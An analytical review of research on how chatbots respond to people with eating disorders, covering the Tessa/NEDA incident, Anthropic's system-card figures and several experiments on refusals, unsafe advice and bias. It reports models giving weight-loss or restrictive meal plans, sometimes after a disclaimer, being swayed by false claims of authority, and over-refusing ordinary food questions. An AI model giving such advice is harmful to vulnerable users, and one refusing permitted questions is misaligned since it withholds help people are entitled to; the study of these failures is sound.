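In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) collected 3,634 posts from Reddit's eating-disorder communities and the 22,359 replies from other members, all from before the COVID-19 pandemic. They then instructed versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral to reply to the same posts with the kind of support a peer would offer.

The generated replies were generally longer and more polite than the human ones, but also more repetitive and less creative. Empathy scores varied between models. These measures don't show whether a reply was safe, so clinicians read 100 of the generated replies for possible harm. They found some harmful content from all four models, including replies that might reinforce an eating disorder, replies biased in favour of weight loss, and general health advice that ignored the writer's situation or feelings.

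That last finding, that all four models produced at least one harmful reply, is less alarming than it sounds because it doesn't show how often they did so. Suppose each model wrote 25 of the 100 replies and one reply in ten was harmful. A given model would then have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of producing at least one harmful reply, and the chance that all four would do so is about 74%. The same finding would be even more likely if half the replies were harmful.

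The clinicians' review also covered only the generated replies. Members of these communities sometimes encourage each other's illness, and a chatbot that did so less often might be an improvement, even if some of its replies were harmful. To find out, clinicians would have to review members' replies alongside the generated ones without knowing which were which. They might still recognize many of the generated replies by their politeness and length.

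### How Tessa came to give weight-loss advice

In 2023, Tessa, a chatbot run for the US eating-disorder charity NEDA, failed while people were using it. NEDA had offered it free since February 2022. Fitzsimmons-Craft designed its content as an interactive prevention programme and a company called Cass operated it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Tessa grew out of careful research. A 2021 study co-written by Fitzsimmons-Craft found that a chatbot could reduce women's concerns about weight and shape and might prevent some eating disorders, according to a WIRED report in the same database.

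Tessa originally chose from a limited set of prewritten replies, which was supposed to stop it from giving dangerous advice. Winecoff and Klyman report that, according to NEDA, the technology provider later replaced this system with a generative model without NEDA's knowledge. The new model could write replies that no specialist had checked.

Michigan Public (2023) reported that Maxwell tried Tessa in the spring of 2023, after hearing that NEDA was closing its long-running telephone helpline and promoting the chatbot. Tessa gave her weight-loss advice. She posted about it online, and NEDA took the chatbot down. According to Gizmodo, Alexis Conason, a psychologist who tried Tessa before it was taken down, got the same language about "healthy and sustainable" weight loss.

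Another account in the AI Incident Database suggests that the old and new systems may have been running at the same time. Tessa advised a tester on which foods to limit. When the tester asked whether this would help with weight loss, Tessa answered with material about its body-image programme. If so, the chatbot still had the approved material but also gave advice that contradicted it.

An eating-disorder charity should expect many of its chatbot's users to be vulnerable, whatever they ask, so nobody had to infer a hidden motive to see the problem. In the interviews, Fitzsimmons-Craft said that a chatbot's reply might be right for the general population and "just wrong for this population". Advice about gradual weight loss is a good example.

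The number of people who received such advice is unknown. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, told VentureBeat that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that the charity "hadn't seen anything like that", according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. Gizmodo reported 2,500 users and noted that outsiders couldn't tell how many had received harmful replies. NEDA's statement is reassuring only if the charity checked thoroughly. If it relied on complaints, the patient trust described in *Private Yet Social* suggests that it could have missed many failures. Thompson also said that Cass had reported unusual activity that might have come from malicious users or bots, but that wouldn't explain why Maxwell and Conason got similar advice.

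*All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary, treats the case as evidence that an AI model can have flaws even after randomized trials. A simpler lesson is that research on prewritten replies doesn't show that a generative system that later replaces them is safe, even if the name and purpose stay the same. Prewritten replies weren't perfectly safe either, as the praise for visible bones had shown, but clinicians could read all of them and correct the bad ones.

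Winecoff and Klyman's 15 interviewees included Fitzsimmons-Craft and Maxwell. The interviews and the Tessa case therefore aren't entirely independent evidence, and Tessa probably influenced which risks came up in the interviews.

### What Anthropic reports about Claude

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, has separate sections for disordered eating and for suicide and self-harm. According to *Section 8*, an independent summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic split the two topics in that card earlier the same year.

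On claude.ai, its own chat service, Anthropic uses standing instructions called a system prompt to tell Claude not to give exact numbers about food or dieting if it notices signs of disordered eating. The prompt also directs Claude to refer people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline, because the NEDA line has closed. The rule about numbers works only if Claude recognizes the signs, so someone whose only sign is a newly coined term might still get the numbers. OpenAI's rule for teenagers avoids this problem because it depends on the age they give.

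Anthropic tests Claude on single requests that could reinforce disordered eating and counts a reply as harmless if it doesn't help with the harm. It also measures how often Claude refuses harmless questions about nutrition, body image, and treatment or recovery. It runs both tests on claude.ai and through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. Through the API, Claude gets no system prompt unless the developer writes one.

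| Model | Harmless replies to risky requests: API | Harmless replies to risky requests: claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: API | Harmless requests refused: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 95.69% | 99.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 96.89% | 99.67% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Sonnet 5 | 97.07% | 99.55% | 0.09% | 0.31% |
| Fable 5 | 97.88% | 99.64% | 0% | 0% |

These scores are high, but through the API, Fable 5.1 failed on 4.3% of risky requests about eating, compared with only 0.7% of those about suicide and self-harm. Combining the topics in one section, instead of separating them, could have hidden this weakness. The eating requests may have been harder, or the grading stricter.

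Fable 5.1 failed on disordered eating about twice as often as Mythos 5 (4.3% versus 2.1%), and the margins of error don't overlap, so Anthropic is generous in describing their results as comparable. Mythos 5 had the same API score as Fable 5, but on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 were too close to separate. Anthropic does say elsewhere in the card that disordered eating contributed to Fable 5.1's lower overall score compared with Opus 5.

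The system prompt seems to make a large difference, since Fable 5.1's failure rate was only 0.6% on claude.ai. A charity that built its own chatbot through the API would start from the higher rate unless it wrote similar instructions. Anthropic encourages developers to add safeguards like its own for people in distress, but users can't easily tell whether a product has them.

The refusal rates are close to zero, which is good news for people who have met with suspicion when asking ordinary questions about food. But Anthropic counts a refusal only when Claude declines to engage, so a polite reply that left out everything useful would not count as one. This matters because the models in CarryOnBench often withheld harmless information they could have provided.

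### What the scores leave out

Anthropic also has policy experts read longer conversations about disordered eating, but it publishes their observations without a score. For suicide and self-harm, it publishes both observations and a score. Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single requests about self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. On claude.ai, it behaved appropriately throughout 94% of longer conversations.

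Some drop is inevitable because a longer conversation offers more chances to fail. If every reply had a 99.3% chance of being acceptable and failures were independent, ten replies would all be acceptable about 93% of the time, still far above 60%. The longer tests also use a simulated user with planned tactics and a different grading standard, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a high score on single requests is weak evidence of how a model handles a long conversation, and a person with an eating disorder may well have many long conversations.

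The reviewers also observed that the new model was less likely than Mythos 5 to volunteer personal figures, such as estimated calorie needs, when users described binge eating or purging. When users described restricting food, it still tended to calculate such figures, usually in support of advice to eat more. A single-request test might well miss this problem because the advice favors recovery, even though the user could turn the numbers into a target.

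Across several subjects, the reviewers also found that the model sometimes helped before the user's intent was clear, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set. It was somewhat more easily swayed than Mythos 5 by explanations that made a harmful request seem legitimate. Anthropic says these patterns were not pervasive, but they are the ones that would matter most when a teenager poses as a worried parent.

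Anthropic (2026) gives similar information about the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in its Transparency Hub, which summarizes its system cards. Through the API, the model gave harmless replies to 95.64% of risky requests about eating, slightly below Opus 5, and it refused no harmless requests. Reviewers found its replies shorter and warmer, and it was less likely to state without caveats that a user had an eating disorder. But when users shared pictures of their bodies in ambiguous circumstances, it was more likely than Opus 5 to evaluate their bodies, for example by commenting on whether a waist was slim enough for modelling. The system prompt on claude.ai reduced this.

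Anthropic does test ambiguous requests, but the summary gives no score for them. The published percentages cover requests the company has already sorted into risky and harmless, and the four people's questions about how to get used to eating less would be hard to put in either group. Anthropic says that users' intentions in conversations about suicide and self-harm are "often genuinely ambiguous".

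The system card's section on disordered eating doesn't give the number of requests tested or the results for each of the seven languages. It also doesn't separate anorexia from binge-eating disorder or mention coded terms. A model could have done worst on requests that use coded terms without changing the published average much.

All these results concern Claude, so they don't show how safely ChatGPT or Gemini would answer. Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations itself. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared Anthropic's reporting with OpenAI's and Google's to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents are, but it did not evaluate the models directly. Checking Anthropic's percentages would require the test requests, or a new set written by independent specialists.

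### What one conversation can prove

Maxwell needed only one conversation to prove that Tessa could give weight-loss advice, but proving that a chatbot is safe takes far more. If 1% of conversations went wrong, someone who held 300 of them would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A single report can therefore reveal a problem that a large test missed, especially if the product has changed since the test, but measuring how common the problem is requires a planned sample.

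Testimony is also weak evidence about causes. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Claude calculated figures for people who described restricting food, and they could see from the conversations what its replies were meant to achieve. To learn whether describing food restriction prompted the figures, researchers would have to send the same request with and without that description. Experiments can make this comparison, and *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tests replies to eating-disorder questions with feedback from clinicians.

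Patients can describe what they wanted from a chatbot's answer and what they did with it, which experiments with invented users can't show. However, the participants in *Private Yet Social* didn't always recognize when a reply was harmful. Clinicians can recognize harm, but they usually aren't there when the patient asks. A better study would ask patients what they wanted from each conversation and what they did afterwards, and have clinicians judge the same replies separately. It could then show how often a chatbot misread the person and whether the misreading caused harm.

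## Experiments with eating-disorder questions

A person might tell a chatbot they have anorexia and ask an ordinary question, such as "Can I eat butter?" Another might say only that they want to eat well, then make a risky request for a severely restrictive meal plan. If the chatbot treats them differently, the reason could be what they disclosed or what they asked for. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that vary the two separately. Wang and colleagues took real questions from a forum and changed only the description of the person asking.

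### Who is asking, and for what

Each of Pucci and colleagues' 11,712 prompts combines a context with a request. Neutral contexts include wanting to eat well or lose weight. In risky contexts, the user usually discloses an eating disorder, but sometimes claims medical authority or asks on behalf of a friend. Ordinary requests are for meal ideas or advice on whether the user can eat a particular food. Some risky requests are for a very restrictive meal plan. Others are about eating things that aren't food, such as chalk, because some people with severe restrictive eating do this.

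The researchers sent the prompts to three small open models from 2024 (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) without a system prompt. They turned off the randomness in the models' output, so any difference between a model's replies had to come from the prompt. Software rules then sorted the replies. A refusal counted as partial if it started by declining but went on to give advice, and as full if it gave none. The table shows the share of full refusals.

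| Context and request | Prompts | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context, ordinary request | 552 | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral context, risky request | 264 | 1.9% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Risky context, ordinary request | 7,422 | 94.4% | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| Risky context, risky request | 3,474 | 82.9% | 96.6% | 69.5% |

The paper describes the four conditions as balanced, but its templates and percentages imply the very unequal numbers in the second column.

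Gemma seems to refuse the wrong requests. It refused 94% of ordinary requests in risky contexts, and nearly all of those contexts included the disclosure of an eating disorder. In neutral contexts, it answered 95% of risky requests without even a partial refusal.

The 95% figure is misleading, though. Of the 264 risky requests in neutral contexts, 240 are about eating things like chalk, and only 24 are for a restrictive meal plan. The software counts any direct answer as "no refusal", apparently including a plain "no". A model that always advised against eating chalk would therefore appear highly compliant.

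Gemma must have directly answered at least 11 of the 24 requests for a restrictive plan, since it fully or partially refused only 13 of all 264 prompts. The true number is probably higher, because a separate count found common foods in 23 of the 24 replies. So Gemma did give restrictive advice to people who hadn't disclosed a disorder, but the evidence comes from a single request with 24 different openings.

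### What the clinician judged safe

A clinician who specializes in eating disorders and co-authored the paper judged 268 of the replies, about a quarter from each of the four conditions. A reply counted as unsafe if it could plausibly sustain restrictive or compulsive eating, even if it also recommended professional help.

Of the 208 replies that gave advice, the clinician judged 93 (44.7%) safe by this standard. The paper presents 44.7% as the share for the whole sample, but that figure excludes the 60 full refusals. The clinician rated all 60 safe, so the overall share is 153 of 268, or 57%.

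The ratings counted every full refusal as safe, so they could not detect over-refusal. A model that refused all 268 prompts would have had a perfect score. Gemma came close to refusing every prompt when the context was risky and the request was ordinary. In the clinician's sample, it fully refused all 23 prompts from that condition.

A chatbot has clinical reasons to be cautious even with a question about butter. People with eating disorders may repeatedly ask for permission to eat, and according to Pucci and colleagues, answering can keep that habit going. A cheerful "yes" followed by a remark about portion size could make things worse. But a refusal leaves the person as worried about butter as before. The specialists the researchers consulted thought pointing people to a factsheet might not be enough, especially for those who were isolated, and suggested that a chatbot could ask reflective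 questions. The ratings don't show whether Gemma's refusals included questions like these.

Qwen had the opposite problem, giving advice in all 23 of its replies to ordinary requests in risky contexts. The clinician judged 21 of those replies unsafe. When the request was risky too, a smaller share of its replies were unsafe (15 of 22). A likely explanation is that most risky requests in the full set concern things nobody should eat, which a model can easily reject without knowing anything about eating disorders. According to the paper, the clinician's comments also suggest that models handle obvious physical danger better than dangerous advice that resembles ordinary dieting.

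Some replies began with a warning or a suggestion to see a specialist, then supplied a meal plan anyway. Pucci and colleagues call this "disclaimer-compliance". It is worrying because the careful opening could make the advice seem approved. Human annotators found ten partial refusals of this general kind among the 268 replies, though the software found them in only 0.24% of all replies.

The clinician judged seven of Gemma's 23 replies and seven of Llama's unsafe even when the context was neutral, the request was ordinary and nothing in the prompt indicated an eating disorder. In comments, the clinician criticized calorie counts, talk of moderation and repeated recommendations of stereotypically "clean" foods. A reader with an eating disorder might well fixate on such details, but many other people would find the replies harmless, so these ratings measure risk to a vulnerable reader rather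 than to the average one.

The researchers also counted words linked to "food noise", a term for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. Their lists include calories and restriction, but also "broccoli", "eggs", "fresh" and "sliced". Almost any useful meal suggestion would match these lists, so a high count is weak evidence of harm. According to the paper's text, such words took up a smaller share of all three models' replies when both context and request were risky. Excluding full refusals, however, the share in Llama's replies was 9.4% in the fully neutral condition and 9.8% in the fully risky one, so its overall share fell because it refused more often.

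### Qwen's missing refusals

The automatic results for Qwen don't match the human ones. When the context was risky, the software classified 46% of Qwen's replies to ordinary requests and 70% of its replies to risky ones as full refusals. At those rates, the clinician's sample of 45 Qwen replies from risky contexts should have contained about 26 full refusals. It contained none, a gap far too large to be chance. Llama's results also differ, with the software classifying 97% of its replies as full refusals when both parts of the prompt were risky, compared with 57% for the human annotators.

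The paper says that the sample of 45 prompts preserved the variety of requests, and it discusses the clinician's comments on questions about particular foods. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the zero refusals, that nearly all the prompts asked for meal ideas or plans. Qwen fully refused only 4% of those requests, compared with 59% of questions about whether someone could eat a particular item.

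The software may also have mistaken some of Qwen's answers for refusals. In risky contexts, 94% of Qwen's replies about particular foods contained a word from the researchers' list of restriction terms, yet the software classed more than half of the replies as full refusals, so many of those supposed refusals must have contained a listed word. This is only weak evidence that they gave advice, because the list includes everyday words such as "small" and "limit".

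The researchers measured the software's reported accuracy of 99.6% on the same 268 replies they had used to develop its rules, so the figure is little evidence of how well the rules work on other replies. Pucci and colleagues say that the two sets of results show the same trend. That is a fair description of Gemma's results, but Qwen's automatically measured refusal rates in risky contexts should carry little weight until someone has checked a new sample by hand.

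The mix of requests also undermines the paper's finding that false claims of medical authority make Qwen much more compliant. Qwen answered 94% of prompts with such a claim and 48% of those without any false framing. But judging by the numbers of prompts, every prompt with a claim of authority asked for meal ideas or a plan, which Qwen rarely refused anyone. It answered about 98% of the same kinds of requests when the user simply disclosed a disorder, so claiming authority went with slightly more refusals.

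### Real questions with invented profiles

Prompts made from templates are easy to compare, but few people write that way. Wang and colleagues used 97 questions from an online forum. They used GPT-4o-mini to find posts that asked for help, chose 100 of these at random, and dropped three very short ones. The questions often contain the community's jargon and sometimes mention the writer's height, weight or gender.

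The paper describes the source of these questions inconsistently. Its methods section calls it a forum that supports people with eating disorders and body dysmorphia, while its abstract calls it a pro-anorexia community. A forum can be both, but the label affects what we should assume about the writers. People on a support forum may be asking how to resist an urge to restrict, while those in a pro-anorexia community may more often want help acting on it. The researchers did not sort the questions by what the writers wanted, so the experiment can't show whether models responded differently to these two aims.

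Three recent open models, GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, answered each question once without a user profile and 16 times with different profiles. Another language model had written the profiles in the style of a pro-anorexia community on X, with details such as hobbies and pets. Each profile stated two of the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. 70% of the profiles also openly signalled an eating disorder, for example by saying that the user was relapsing. Each model wrote 1,649 replies, 17 to each question.

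Claude graded each reply in the seven risk categories from Winecoff and Klyman's interviews, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. The safety score is the total divided by the maximum of 14. A reply that gave dangerous dieting instructions but was low-risk in the other six categories would score 12 out of 14, or 86%. The average score can therefore be high even when some replies fail seriously, and the share of high-risk ratings is easier to interpret.

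High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the models received only the question. Adding a profile raised the average safety score by six to eight points, to 82.8% for GLM, 79.5% for Gemma and 67.7% for Qwen. Profiles that openly signalled an eating disorder raised it by 10 to 14 points compared with no profile.

These improvements may be underestimates, because the grading was stricter for users who showed signs of vulnerability. General dietary figures counted as medium risk for users without such signs and high risk for users with them. The same reply could therefore lose points because the user had a profile.

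The models were best at not helping users hide symptoms, and worst at not giving unsuitable general advice and not encouraging disordered behaviour. Profiles lowered the scores in one category. When users disclosed a disorder, the models became more careful with advice but did less to correct narrow ideas about who gets eating disorders.

Only 0.04% of replies, or about two in 4,947, were refusals. This doesn't show that newer models have stopped declining, because Wang and colleagues counted only flat refusals. Pucci and colleagues counted any reply that declined and gave no usable advice, including sympathetic replies that directed the user to a specialist. Wang and colleagues could give such a sympathetic reply their best grade if it addressed what the person had asked.

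Every question came from the eating-disorder forum, so this experiment couldn't measure over-refusal either. Measuring it would have required similar questions from people without an eating disorder and a grade for withholding useful information.

### How reliable was the grading?

To check Claude's grades, an annotator with clinical expertise graded 90 of the replies to questions without profiles. The two gave the same grade in 74% of 628 judgments. Claude's risk grade was lower than the annotator's in 18% and higher in 7%, so the models were probably less safe than Claude graded them.

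Claude understated risk most often for help with hiding symptoms, in 25% of judgments, and the models appeared safest in this same category. Agreement was weakest for narrow views about eating disorders, the only category in which profiles seemed to make replies worse. Both results need human review.

The annotator saw only the replies, while Claude also saw the original posts, which may explain some of their disagreements. For example, a vague answer about loose clothing means something different if the question was about hiding weight loss. Nobody checked the replies to users with profiles, so we don't know whether Claude's grading changed with a user's race, gender or body size.

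### Did the models understand the jargon?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often fail to respond to vulnerability implied by a user's language. The experiment broadly supports this, since the replies were riskier when the models were given only the question. But it doesn't show whether the jargon made them riskier.

All 97 questions kept their original wording, so bad advice in reply to a question full of jargon has several possible explanations. The model may not have understood the terms, it may have understood them but treated the request as ordinary dieting, or it may give the same bad advice to anyone who asks about weight loss. Updating the model's vocabulary would help only with the first problem.

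The profiles don't show which explanation is correct, because they add several cues at once. They are written in community style, most openly signal a disorder, and many state a current and target BMI. A model could improve by reacting to the word "relapsing" without understanding anything else.

The published averages do offer a clue about how much the style itself mattered. If all profiles together raised safety by about seven points, and the 70% with an open signal raised it by about 12, the gain from the remaining 30% would be:

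(7 − 0.7 × 12) / 0.3 ≈ −5 points

This is a rough estimate, and other values within the reported ranges give anything from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 13. Still, it suggests that a profile in the community's style did little to make models careful unless it explicitly referred to an eating disorder.

A direct test would be to rewrite each question in plain English and keep everything else the same. If the plain version got safer replies, the jargon would be part of the problem. If both versions got equally poor replies, the models would be failing for some other reason. A third version could replace the jargon with a plain statement of what it implies about the writer, which would show how much the replies could improve if a model understood the jargon.

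### Body size, gender and race

The largest difference between profiles involved body size. For identical questions, replies to users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher than replies to users with a high BMI in Gemma and GLM, and 25 points higher in Qwen.

Wang and colleagues see this as consistent with the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin people. Relying on that stereotype would be a dangerous error, because people with eating disorders who don't look ill may already struggle to be taken seriously. But the low-BMI users are underweight and want to weigh even less, which is itself a warning sign, whereas the high-BMI users want to lose weight from a level at which a doctor might recommend it. Some extra caution towards the first group is right, and the experiment can't distinguish it from prejudice.

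The stereotype would be easier to detect if a larger user and a thinner user openly reported the same eating disorder and neither gave a target weight. If both said they were relapsing, they would deserve equally careful advice. Since most of the profiles signaled a disorder, the researchers may already have enough data to analyze these users separately.

The other differences were smaller, generally under five points. Women received safer replies than men, and White users received safer replies than Black or Asian users, with no significant difference between Black and Asian users. With so many matched replies, even a small difference can be statistically significant. A gap of a few points would matter more if it came from occasional dangerous replies than from many slightly vaguer ones, but the average could be the same in both cases.

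Body size affects a chatbot's answers much less when researchers ask it to identify a problem than when they ask it for advice. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.4 a description of someone with a restrictive eating disorder, varied the person's weight, and compared its answers with published answers from clinicians.

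| Weight of the person described | ChatGPT identified an actual or possible eating disorder | Clinicians did so |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 47% |
| Average | 100% | 21% |
| Higher | 90% | 16% |

ChatGPT also recommended specialized treatment every time, whatever the person's weight, while at most 35% of clinicians did. It recognized binge-eating disorder in a second description every time, compared with 59% of members of the public. Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 gave similar results.

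The comparison with clinicians is striking, but the researchers used only two descriptions and submitted each one 20 times. This shows that ChatGPT answers consistently, but not that it would do as well with 20 different patients. The prompts also asked it to identify a problem, which strongly hinted that there was one.

For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 patient descriptions and gave them to ten language model versions from five families. Half described unmistakable anorexia, and the other half were deliberately ambiguous. The models diagnosed anorexia in virtually all of the unmistakable cases but in only 23.6% of the ambiguous ones.

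The 23.6% is not a success rate, because some of the descriptions were ambiguous. In one, the patient's appetite fell after a stressful event and they became withdrawn, so depression would be a reasonable diagnosis. The differences in results between patients are harder to justify, because the researchers changed only each patient's introductory description and kept the clinical text identical.

The odds of an anorexia diagnosis were 0.43 times as high for women as for men. Odds can make differences sound larger than they are. If models diagnosed anorexia in 30% of the men, this ratio would imply a diagnosis in about 16% of the women. The odds of an anorexia diagnosis were 2.9 times as high for Asian patients as for White patients. For depression, the odds were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 9.6 times as high for Latine patients (a gender-neutral term for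 Latino and Latina).

The table compares the directions of these biases, along with a difference in Llama's refusals that Pucci and colleagues found.

| Study | What it measured | Body size | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Safety of advice | Much safer for low-BMI users | Slightly safer for women | Slightly safer for White users |
| *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* | Recognition of a restrictive disorder | Slightly lower at higher weight | Not reported | Not reported |
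| McCalla and colleagues | Anorexia diagnosis in ambiguous cases | Not varied | Less likely for women | More likely for Asian than White patients |
| Pucci and colleagues | Full refusals by Llama | Not varied | 67% for men, 57% for women, 47% for nonbinary people | Not varied |

The stereotype of the thin White woman doesn't explain all of these results. It fits the advice that Wang and colleagues collected, but it should make an anorexia diagnosis more likely for women than for men, and McCalla and colleagues found the opposite. A competing stereotype about depression could be responsible. Clinicians diagnose depression more readily in women than in men with identical symptoms, and models may have learned to do the same, labeling some ambiguous cases in women as depression instead of anorexia. The studies also used different models and tasks, so a bias in one needn't appear in another.

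Refusal rates also varied with the disorder named in the prompt. Llama fully refused 82% of prompts that mentioned anorexia nervosa and 41% of those that mentioned binge-eating disorder. Pucci and colleagues suggest that models have stronger safeguards for better-known terms. Qwen's results roughly fit this idea, though they come from the questionable automatic counts. Gemma's and Llama's fit less well. Orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with eating healthily, is surely less familiar than bulimia, yet Llama refused at about the same rate for both. Gemma refused about 90% of prompts for both orthorexia and anorexia. The pattern of fewer refusals is clearer for binge-eating disorder than for unfamiliar terms in general, perhaps because models associate the disorder with eating too much and treat advice to eat less as helpful.

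### Recognizing an illness and acting on it

The studies that tested diagnosis seem to contradict those that tested advice. ChatGPT almost never missed an eating disorder in a written case, while the open models often gave risky advice to people from an eating-disorder forum. The use of different models may explain part of the difference. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* also points out that most demonstrations of models detecting mental illness have used structured case descriptions in controlled settings.

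*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested both how models recognize mental health crises and how they reply to them. The researchers collected 2,046 user messages covering suicidal thoughts, self-harm and four other kinds of crisis, but not eating disorders. They first compared how three models sorted a smaller set of messages into categories. GPT-4o-mini agreed most with human experts, so they used it to label the whole collection. They then asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini, to reply to the same messages.

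GPT-4o-mini, the best of the five models at labelling a crisis, was among the three that gave markedly more unsafe replies. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. The result shows that a model can score well at recognising a crisis and still give bad advice, although these were fairly small or older models and another language model scored their replies.

Longer conversations give a model more information. The mPACT benchmark from mpathic, a company that tests AI systems for safety, uses conversations written by clinicians, in which signs of illness may appear gradually and look like dieting, discipline or fitness. According to mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), trained clinicians rather than a model scored the replies. They assessed whether the chatbot detected the risk, interpreted it correctly and responded well.

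All six models did worse in conversations about eating disorders than in those about suicide. GeekWire reported that eating disorders were the weakest area in the benchmark, with scores close to a neutral baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to what clinicians wanted and had the lowest rate of harmful behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when the risk was high than when the signs were subtle. GPT-5.2 was often supportive but was also the most likely to give harmful information, so a supportive tone is not a reliable sign that a model is safe.

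The company's announcement doesn't give separate eating-disorder scores for detection, interpretation and response, so we can't tell whether the models missed the signs or noticed them and replied badly. mpathic also has a commercial interest in finding room for improvement, since leading AI companies pay it to help improve their models, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). mpathic says it applies the same standards to every model, whether or not the developer is a client. The experts also overlap. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who designed Tessa's original content, co-authored Wang and colleagues' paper and publicly endorsed mPACT.

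### Why the knowledge may not reach the advice

A model can recognize an eating disorder more easily in a case description than in a request for weight-loss advice. The case description collects the symptoms in one place, attributes them to a patient and ends with a question to which "an eating disorder" is a possible answer. Someone asking for weight-loss advice may give only a goal and one or two clues. The model isn't asked whether the person is ill, and it can write a fluent, practical reply without considering the question.

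Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, told Axios that models tend to agree with users because their training encourages them to be helpful. When a user's goal is a symptom of an eating disorder, agreeing with the user supports the disorder.

A model should also be less confident when it sees the same clue in an ordinary conversation than in a case description, because eating disorders are much rarer among chatbot users than in a collection of case descriptions.

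The model should still take the clue into account. With the penalties used earlier, even a 10% chance that a full answer would do serious harm makes a bounded answer the better choice. A model could be right that the person probably isn't ill and still be wrong to supply a strict meal plan. Case-recognition tests miss this mistake because they check only whether the model identifies the most likely explanation, while a model giving advice also has to allow for less likely ones.

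A model may also identify the danger and help anyway, as GPT-5.4 did in Uppaal and colleagues' tests. This is easier to see in disclaimer-compliance, where a reply advises someone with anorexia to see a specialist and then gives them a meal plan. The advice shows that the model took the anorexia into account, so a failure to recognize the illness can't explain the meal plan.

To find out which problem is most common, researchers could give each model the same forum question in two separate conversations. In one, they would use the writer's own words to ask for advice. In the other, they would ask what the question suggests about the writer's health and how likely each possibility is. If a model missed the illness when asked directly, it would need better knowledge of eating disorders or of the community's language. If it identified the illness only when asked, telling it to consider the writer's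 health before answering might be enough. None of these studies made this comparison using eating-disorder questions.
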